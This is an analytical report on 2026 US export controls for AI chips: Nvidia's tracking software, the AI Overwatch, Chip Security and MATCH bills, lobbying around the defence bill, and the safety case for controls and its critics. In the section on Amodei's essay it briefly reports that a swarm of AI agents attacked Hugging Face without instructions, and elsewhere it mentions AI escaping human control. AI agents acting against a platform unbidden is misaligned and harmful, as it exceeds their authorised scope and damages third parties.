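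In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a seller with customers in Malaysia, called the new American requirements "another hurdle" but said his company would certainly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. One seller's opinion is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that buyers will accept tracking in return for access.

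The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking in general is infeasible. Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called it untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now planned to require tracking software for a whole class of foreign customers, and said that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips. Blackwell chips could prove their identity, the first half of ping-based verification, without new hardware.

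The second half remained unproven at this scale. In its May description, Nvidia does not mention timing signals from trusted servers. It says operators can view their chips in groups enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, which suggests the software may rely partly on what the operator enters. If so, a dishonest operator could enter a false location. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how audits would establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for customers who refuse.

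The 100,000 chips are also fewer than the Action Fund thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 alone. The requirement covers companies that run data centres, but a shell company that relabels and reships chips never has to turn them on or install any software.

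## The AI Overwatch Act and the campaign to put controls into law, January to October 2026

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 18 December 2025, the day Trump signed a defence bill without the GAIN AI Act. Mast's bill would put limits on chip exports into law and give Congress a say in each licence. Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. In 2026 his bill, the Chip Security Act and a third bill on chipmaking machines became the main candidates for inclusion in the next defence bill.

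### Which chips the bill would cover

Mast's first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would have made BIS require a licence for any advanced data-centre chip going to a company based in China or five other countries, or to a company whose parent was based there. Roll Call reported that in January the committee approved a substitute with two thresholds. Chips above the lower threshold would need a licence, and chips above the higher one could not go to countries of concern.

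The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast filed in June for the House defence bill, has the same structure and specifies the thresholds. The licence requirement starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for denser chips, and also applies to any chip that reads its memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The prohibition starts at a TPP of 21,000, the same threshold BIS used in its January rule.

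| Chip | TPP | Treatment for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed, because of its memory speed |
| H200 | 15,832 | Licence needed |
| A new chip as powerful as the H200, first marketed in 2027 | 15,832 | Prohibited |
| B30A | 27,000 to 30,000 | Prohibited |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | Prohibited |

The third row follows from a rule for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. The prohibition on these chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for denser chips. Nvidia had repeatedly designed chips to fit just under American limits, and this rule would leave it little room to do so again, because a new chip for China could have hardly more arithmetic power than the H20.

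The text also prohibits chips with a performance density of 21 or more. The H200 falls just below this limit. It uses the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

The prohibition has no end date, but BIS could change the thresholds after two years if an interagency committee approved the change by majority vote. The two years would start when the Commerce Department sent Congress the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy.

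### What BIS would have to certify

The June text would cancel every existing licence to sell these chips to countries of concern. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after Congress received the strategy. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell chips could end the freeze quickly, while a more hawkish one could keep the freeze in place by never finishing the strategy.

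The strategy would have to set out how to "win the artificial intelligence race". It would also have to assess whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is the central claim in Nvidia's case for selling. None of its required contents concern accidents, testing or loss of control over AI.

After the freeze, BIS could license an H200 sale only if it first certified to two congressional committees that:

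- the buyer did not and would not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and the US government had no information to the contrary;
- the sale would not make chips, or parts such as high-bandwidth memory, harder for Americans to get;
- the sale would not reduce the American lead in total installed computing power;
- the sale would not harm national security.

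Officials would find it hard to give the assurance about military links for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of companies accused of aiding China's military. The condition on computing power is easier to meet than it looks, because it applies to each licence separately. Alibaba's 75,000 approved H200s have about 0.3 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, so an official could call them harmless. But together, the nearly 880,000 chips BIS had approved by May 2026 have roughly as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

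Mast softened the condition on American supply. His December version required enough chip parts to meet "the entirety of the demand" from Americans, which would have blocked nearly all sales during a shortage. The later text requires only that a sale has no adverse effect. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group that supported the bill, defended this condition as Warren had defended the GAIN AI Act, arguing that American firms should not have to wait in line behind Chinese ones.

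### What Congress could block

BIS would have to wait 30 days after sending its certification before issuing the licence. During that time, Congress could stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution, which both houses must pass and send to the president. Supporters compared this to the process Congress set up in 1976 for reviewing foreign arms sales.

The comparison suggests that Congress would rarely block a sale. The 1976 law originally let the two houses stop an arms sale without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Since then, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. In 2019 both houses voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

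An attempt to block a chip licence would face the same problem, because the president's own officials would have proposed the licence. If every member voted, opponents would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. The arms law lets the president skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, but Mast's text has no such exception.

Opponents of a sale would also have to get a vote within 30 days. Mast's December version gave resolutions priority in both houses, but his June text did not, so party leaders could let the 30 days pass without a vote. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced on 30 April, does not provide for a joint resolution.

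| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited tier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wait before BIS can issue a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Joint resolution can block a licence | Yes | No provision | Yes |
| Priority for a vote | Yes | No | No |

The wait is longer in summer to account for the congressional recess. But the June text still gives Congress only 30 days to enact a resolution, so the extra month would not give members more time to pass one.

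The review would be more useful as a source of information. The public learned only in November 2026 which companies had received approval for H200s, up to eleven months after the approvals. Under any of the three versions, two committees would have seen the buyer and the quantity a month before each approval, in time to press the Commerce Department. The prohibited tier would constrain a president more than the review would, because he could not approve a Blackwell sale without a change in the law or the thresholds.

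### The committee vote of 21 January

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Mast argued that the chips had military uses. He said Jensen Huang could sell as many as he wanted if they were only for video games, but the bill was about "the future of military warfare". In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies", though only Tencent was then on the Pentagon's list of such companies.

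Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred a ban on H200 sales, but he voted for the bill because it would delay those sales, let Congress review them and stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. The committee then rejected, along party lines, a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Republicans were willing to restrict Trump's policy but not to condemn it. FDD Action (2026) took the same approach when it endorsed the Senate version, saying the bill would "codify" Trump's prohibition on Blackwell exports. That was accurate for Blackwell, but the bill would also have cancelled the H200 licences his administration was granting.

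Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, made the only detailed criticism at the meeting. "Congress is not a good regulator," he said, and he wanted the review at the start of the application process so that it would not delay chip production. His concern was reasonable, since BIS had expected about 100 more applications a year under its January rule, and each approval would need its own certification and waiting period. But an early review would require Congress to judge applications before officials had set the licence conditions.

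Americans for Responsible Innovation had supported the bill since December. FDD Action and the conservative group American Compass had too, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The alliance behind the H20 letter had therefore held together, and its safety advocates had again accepted a text written entirely in the hawks' terms.

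### Who organised the opposition online

The week before the vote, David Sacks opposed the bill on X, sharing a post that claimed it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and adding "Correct." The post also alleged that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill. Mast and all 15 co-sponsors were Republicans, although this does not show who helped to draft it. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s if he wanted, but said, "I advise the opposite."

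Conservative influencers attacked the bill in very similar words. Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), an investigation for the online publication Model Republic, named the activist Laura Loomer, Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale and the commentator Ryan Fournier among them. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston wrote that more than a dozen accounts posted within 27 hours of one another and that two made the same typing error.

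Mast accused the influencers of taking money and copying Nvidia's talking points. Bill Huizenga, the Republican sponsor of the Chip Security Act, also said at the committee meeting that people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions. Neither produced proof of payment. Model Republic's investigation pointed to Influenceable, a company that had recruited influencers in 2023 to defend Ken Paxton, the impeached attorney general of Texas. Several of the accounts appeared to have ties to its earlier campaigns. But Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* quotes Model Republic as acknowledging that another organisation, or none, might have been involved. A month later, Johnston said the evidence pointed to a paid operation, "likely" by Influenceable.

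The posts very probably had a common source, since independent writers were unlikely to produce the same arguments and the same error within a day or so. Payment is plausible given the accounts' history, but the influencers could also have copied one another or a text that somebody circulated for free. The Daily Caller News Foundation found no direct evidence of a paid campaign, and no public evidence shows that Nvidia commissioned one. Nvidia had an obvious interest in defeating the bill, but so did other companies that sell chips to China. If the posts were meant to frighten Republicans on the committee, they had little visible effect, because only two of them voted no, and neither explained his vote at the meeting.

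### The MATCH Act and chipmaking machines

While the Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, the MATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Republican Pete Ricketts, would limit China's ability to make its own. Chinese factories still need foreign machines to make advanced chips, and Dutch and Japanese controls on these machines remain looser than American ones. When only American companies stop selling a type of machine, Chinese factories can often buy a similar one from a Dutch or Japanese competitor, so the American companies lose customers with little effect on China.

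The MATCH Act aims to end this difference by getting allied governments to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China. This would also strengthen the case for chip controls, because Huawei cannot take advantage of Nvidia's absence if its manufacturers lack the machines to expand production. The bill therefore complements a ban on chip sales, but a supporter of Nvidia could also favour it, since it would slow Huawei without reducing Nvidia's sales.

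The Dutch and Japanese governments would bear much of the cost. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Dutch company ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue. That revenue comes from older machines, because ASML has never been allowed to ship its most advanced ones to China.

Accounts of the bill differ on how much choice the allies would have. In July a news report described it as "pushing" them to restrict sales, while The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* later said it would "compel" them. Congress cannot change Dutch or Japanese law. If the two governments refused, Washington's strongest legal tool would be the foreign direct product rule it used against Huawei in 2020. The rule could cover ASML's machines, since the company builds light sources for them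 in San Diego. But using it against close allies' companies would damage relations with governments that the United States needs for the existing controls, and might encourage those companies to design out American parts.

### The three bills enter the defence bill

The House committee had approved versions of all three bills by July. In late June, Mast asked the House Rules Committee to allow his text as an amendment to the House defence bill, and Huizenga filed his tracking measure as a separate amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Supporters afterwards pointed to the Senate's bill as the one with the chip provisions, which suggests the House version lacked them.

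They did better in the Senate. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished on 15 July, cited several unnamed sources who said all three bills would be in the manager's amendment, the package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble before floor debate. It called this "a big win for China hawks". The sponsors had made at least one concession by cutting the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months in this version.

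The Senate had not voted on any of this. On 14 July, Democrats had blocked it from starting debate on the defence bill. The motion received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the overall cost, so the delay was not a judgement on chip exports. But it put Democrats who supported the chip measures in an awkward position, because they were holding up the bill that contained those measures.

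### Nvidia and AMD ask the White House for help

The technology industry largely opposed the three bills, though companies' interests differed. Microsoft said it supported the Overwatch Act, according to Techdirt. Like the GAIN AI Act, that act included a licence exemption for trusted American companies' own data centres abroad.

In late September, Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration to get Congress to remove chip provisions from the defence bill, according to a Politico report summarised by Asianet Newsable. They mainly wanted the language based on the Overwatch Act removed. They also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act, but were not asking for an end to all controls on China. Neither company responded to a request for comment on the report.

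The companies repeated Nvidia's earlier arguments about Chinese chipmakers and lost sales. Industry officials also said that parts of the legislation would be hard to implement. That objection has some force, because a company might fill an order for H200s over many months, and the bill would expose it to a freeze of unknown length, a new review for every licence and the cancellation of existing licences. Lost sales were a less urgent concern for Nvidia, which had just added $150 billion to its share buyback programme.

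Both companies had good access to the president. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had sat at Trump's table at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. But the administration's position was unclear. In January, Mast said that his substitute drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, even though Sacks was publicly attacking the bill. By mid-July the administration had not taken a public position on any of the three bills.

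After the November elections, Mast disclosed that the White House had added provisions to the Overwatch Act on Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. The Korea Times, citing Punchbowl News, reported that administration officials had also given technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it. Technical advice can improve or weaken a bill, so it is poor evidence of support. The data centre provisions are better evidence, because they made the Overwatch Act stricter in an area where Nvidia was lobbying against new limits.

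### How the campaign differed from 2025

The GAIN AI Act had failed in private negotiations between the House and Senate. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it and that the White House backed the effort. Banks later claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

The 2026 campaign started much earlier in the year than the 2025 one. Banks had introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, four months before the final defence bill, and no House committee had approved it. Mast's bill had committee approval by January, a Senate version by April and a place in the Senate package by July. The earlier start gave the sponsors time to negotiate changes and made it harder for opponents to describe the measure as a last-minute addition.

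Its sponsors also had more institutional power. Mast could schedule a vote on his own bill, and his first co-sponsors included John Moolenaar, who chaired the China committee, and Rick Crawford, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The GAIN AI Act also had some powerful supporters, including Moolenaar and the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, but the head of the House committee responsible for export controls did not champion it.

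Mast had announced part of this in February, when he told an industry event that he would work "to codify through the foreign affairs committee in our lane of export controls", as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026) reported. The July news report also described Banks, Warren and other senators pushing for all three measures in the defence bill at the same time. Warren later explained how the bills fitted together, saying that China should get neither the chips nor the machines to make them and that exporters should tag every chip that leaves the country.

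The sponsors may have chosen three bills so that opponents could not defeat all of them at once, and may have started early because of what happened to the GAIN AI Act, but these motives are inferred. The timing of Mast's bill fits. But Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, before anyone knew that the GAIN AI Act would fail, so the package was partly a collection of existing projects. Having three bills also gave chipmakers, equipment makers and allied governments each something to oppose, which could have hurt the sponsors. However, it let negotiators give up one measure and keep the others, which they could not do with the GAIN AI Act.

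## The safety case for controls and its critics, 2026

In 2025, safety advocates mostly argued for chip controls in the hawks' terms, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did in its letter on the H20. In 2026 some of them, above all Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued openly that a lead over China would give American developers time to make AI safe. Some critics of this argument share his fears about AI.

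### The four premises

The safety argument for controls has four premises:

1. Compute limits what frontier developers can build.
2. Controls widen the American lead by keeping compute from Chinese developers.
3. American developers will spend at least part of that lead on caution, such as longer testing.
4. Controls do not make an agreement with Beijing on AI much harder to reach.

Hawks share the first two, and a hawk could have made either of the statements that follow. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the 2022 controls and now works for Anthropic, stated the first at a Senate hearing, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic stated the second in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, crediting the American lead in compute to innovation and to the export controls that defend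 it.

Hawks do not need the other two premises. They value a lead over China even if American companies use all of it to go faster, and they can support controls without expecting any agreement with Beijing. Safety advocates depend much more on the third premise. They can still argue that controls limit the number of frontier developers, and so the number of places where something could go wrong, but that is a small gain if the remaining developers rush just as much.

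### How much time a lead buys

Amodei made the fullest case for the third premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

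Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) explains this argument in *The Race to What?*, a critical reply to the essay.

A simple model shows what this limit means. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead, and measure both countries' speed as a share of the current American pace. The time until China catches up is:

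months until China catches up = 12 ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

If the Americans have a 12-month lead and halve their speed while China advances at full speed, China catches up after 12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 24 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so slowing down gives them 12 extra months.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China catches up | Extra months gained |
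|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | 100% | 24 | 12 |
| 50% | 75% | 48 | 24 |
| 50% | 50% | Never | No limit |

If China continues at full pace, the time gained always equals the lead, no matter how the Americans spread out their slowdown. Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires a lead that long, or controls that also slow China. In the third row, cutting China's pace by a quarter doubles the time gained.

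The model leaves out copying. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so they would probably slow down too if the Americans did. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi, who opposed the H200 sales, also doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself, and puts the American lead higher than Amodei does. But nobody knows the lead precisely, and a cautious government would have to plan for the low end of the estimates.

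### What Anthropic and OpenAI supported

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Amodei compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. "I think this is crazy," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He had also begun to link chips to the pace of development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) quotes him saying the industry could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

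In the September essay, Amodei asked policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation (training on another model's answers). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", the Biden administration's phrase. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

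In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said his international aim was to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Zvi reports that Amodei asked Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, the three measures that supporters wanted in the defence bill.

Anthropic supported those three bills and had already left a trade association over them, as Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. The association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), includes Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. In early September, it had asked the Armed Services committees of both houses to remove all three from the defence bill, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in world markets.

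OpenAI moved later and less openly. On 12 November, Bloomberg reported that the company had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* relays that report and a Politico report from three weeks earlier that OpenAI was lobbying less for strict limits on chip sales. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but OpenAI also made the argument publicly in a policy blueprint on building data centres, claiming that an American chip advantage lets developers pace frontier AI responsibly and gives the United States and its allies more time to strengthen oversight.

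This claim is nearly the same as the third premise. But OpenAI made it in a blueprint that also called for more AI data centres in the United States, to keep up with Chinese investment. Although a company can want more compute and still use it carefully, the blueprint is weak evidence that OpenAI would use a lead to be more cautious.

### The campaign groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the copying of American models as a reason to restrict chip exports. In February, Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange 16 million messages with its model Claude. In April, the White House science office accused China and other countries of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The group's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, then wrote to the head of that office, Michael Kratsios, to ask for an end to exports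 of chips that could help China reproduce American capabilities, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, which cites Nextgov/FCW.

Chip controls can only partly limit copying. A Chinese company needs chips to train a model on the answers it has collected, and more chips let it train a larger one. But the American developer's chips generate the answers, so stopping the collection depends mainly on detecting false accounts. Distillation also weakens the first premise, because it lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute.

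On the right, Humans First describes itself as a conservative movement for keeping AI "in the hands of everyday people". Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran activist of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and has supported Trump since 2016. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" that combined export controls with visa restrictions, as Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. In July another group, Public First Action, announced a $15 million campaign to build Republican support for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

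### Commercial interests and funding

Anthropic and OpenAI gain from chip controls whether or not the safety argument is right. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot threaten to take customers from both companies by offering models close to American ones, often at a fraction of the cost. Will Duncan, a commenter on an online forum, argues that closed frontier models are Anthropic's "moat" (protection from competitors) and that giving chips to China weakens it. Both companies, like Microsoft and Amazon, also benefit if Chinese buyers cannot bid for the same chips.

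A slowdown could suit Anthropic too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. It was also preparing to go public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. If every developer had to slow down, the leader might find it easier to stay ahead.

These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Quitting ITI also put Anthropic at odds with much of its industry. In September 2025, the company gave up paying customers when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China.

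The campaign groups' funding overlaps. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) is openly hostile to Humans First, but it relies on checkable evidence. Fox News Digital reviewed incorporation records that list staff of the Center for AI Safety as the group's first employees, and NBC News reported that the centre lent it start-up money. The centre's lobbying arm also campaigned for the Chip Security Act. Because of these ties, Humans First is not wholly independent evidence that conservatives reached the same conclusions by themselves, though the ties do not make Kremer's views insincere.

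Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded CSET and RAND, also has close links to Anthropic. The foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Transformer.

### Whether companies would spend a lead on caution

A lead over China does not stop American companies from racing one another. Karpf describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money with almost no legal constraints. A company that slows down alone will probably lose customers to an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up. Companies could therefore do no extra testing even if the country had a two-year lead.

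Amodei has proposed using a lead for both purposes. In a 2024 essay, he described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. In 2026, he wanted to use the lead to slow down. Both plans could have relied on the same chip controls.

His September proposal was meant to address competition at home. The first step was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to AI companies, similar to what employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He conceded that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

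That support was missing. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Earlier in the year, he had signed an order under which developers could give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* reports that the scheme was voluntary and that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

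Anthropic, and then OpenAI, voluntarily promised the evaluators full access, but Zvi found that neither was fully providing it, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. He supports the three chip bills but still regards Anthropic's safety standards as "woefully inadequate".

Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns in general that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats AI as an obedient tool of whichever government has it. If American developers cannot control their systems, building them before China does not make anyone safer.

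The best reply is that a lead makes caution possible without guaranteeing it. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that supporting export controls and worrying about a race were not "really opposed", because he was most concerned about a race in which the two countries were equally matched. Without a lead, even a government that wanted its developers to slow down would be afraid to make them. This defends the controls as a first step, but the safety case then also depends on binding rules or an enforceable agreement between companies, which hawks and safety advocates disagree about.

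### What race language does to domestic rules

Opponents of AI regulation have often used China as an argument against it. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Meta-funded American Edge Project made a similar argument against state laws in 2025. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

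Safety advocates who use the same language may strengthen these arguments. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this objection in May 2025, in a comment on a post about the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025) complained that the government was losing the AI race "in the name of winning the AI race", and argued that anyone who prioritized winning should at least try to win. Ngo called this pair of claims "bizarre" and an example of "a surprisingly common mistake from the AI safety community".

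One defence of Zvi is that he was telling people who already wanted to win the race that selling chips defeated their own purpose, which he could do without endorsing the race himself. The defence is logically sound, but a senator who hears safety advocates talk about winning may not notice that the argument is conditional on wanting to win.

Another reply is that companies would have used the race argument against SB 1047 whatever safety advocates had said about Nvidia. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, four years before the first AI chip controls, that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

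Advocates can also dispute the argument's arithmetic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the specific rules safety advocates want would slow American developers' progress by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. He compares this with a tenfold American advantage in compute, which would shrink to about 9.8 if the rules had the same effect as an equivalent reduction in compute. His estimate depends on which rules Congress chooses, and it does not cover a deliberate slowdown such as Amodei's, which is meant to use up much of the lead.

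### Whether controls obstruct an agreement with Beijing

Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma was what to do if China refused to slow down, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"* (2026). He proposes seeking Beijing's cooperation while the United States withholds chips and keeps as large a lead as it can.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Decisive strategic advantage means lasting dominance for whichever country first builds very advanced AI. A Transformer article based largely on a paper he co-wrote warns that belief in such a race could be self-fulfilling, because each government might start racing if it expects the other to. The article found no sign that Beijing was centralising its compute, as a state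 project to build AGI would require. China's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI.

Talk of a race has already hindered Chinese supporters of safety rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told one meeting there that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

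One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese companies may pursue AGI even if the Communist Party does not. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. For a safety advocate worried about accidents, these companies' intentions matter as much as the five-year plan. This is a reason to limit the number of frontier developers, but it does not show that either country could gain lasting dominance.

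A large American lead also makes an agreement harder to negotiate. China is unlikely to sign one that freezes it in second place, and the United States gives up more by accepting equal limits when it is far ahead. The first major American–Soviet limits on nuclear weapons came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

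Beijing's response to Amodei's essay fits these concerns. The government called his proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. The three bills could also cause trouble outside AI. Kasanmascheff notes that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told reporters the MATCH Act might endanger the trade truce and lead China to restrict rare earths again.

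The best evidence for the fourth premise came in September, when Trump hosted Xi Jinping and the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement, which four years of chip controls had not prevented. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept limits on development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Davos that American–Chinese cooperation on safety standards was "vitally needed" and that a slowdown would require coordination.

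Supporters can also argue that Washington could offer access to chips in return for limits. Hawks would probably reject that trade, as they did when the administration treated the H20 as a bargaining chip. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain, and relaxing the controls to get an agreement is the change most likely to break the alliance.

### Who wants binding rules for American developers

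On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about AI legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, which asks for three things:

- safety standards that the government sets and can enforce, in place of companies' voluntary commitments;
- compulsory, independent evaluations of advanced models and of how companies develop them;
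- a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

The signatories warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and did not mention China. The organisation's 2025 H20 letter had discussed China but not these risks, so each audience heard only half of the organisation's case.

The table compares groups that backed chip controls with the list of signatories.

| Organisation | Chip measures it supported | Signed the September letter |
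|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | GAIN AI Act, AI Overwatch Act | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip Security Act | Yes |
| Humans First | Export controls in its October platform | No |
| Anthropic | All three 2026 bills | No |
| OpenAI | Tighter controls, reportedly | No |
| FDD Action | AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act | No |
| Heritage Action, American Compass | All three 2026 bills | No |

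The safety groups signed, but the hawkish groups did not. Many of the other signatories, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, work on consumer protection or democratic reform and had played no visible part in the chip disputes. Safety advocates therefore needed largely different allies for export controls and for domestic rules. One individual signatory, Girish Sastry, links the two causes because he was a lead author of the 2024 paper that made the fullest case for regulating compute.

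A missing signature does not always mean opposition. The signatories wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules", which no AI company was likely to endorse. Amodei's second essay proposes his own legislation, with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also agrees with the signatories that states should be free to go further in most areas.

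Humans First had organised its own letter in May, asking Trump to require safety tests before developers release frontier models. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steve Bannon among the signatories, along with people from the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. All three organisations also signed the September letter. Bannon had also given Senator Jim Banks a platform to promote the GAIN AI Act, so at least one prominent hawk outside Congress wanted both chip controls and binding rules.

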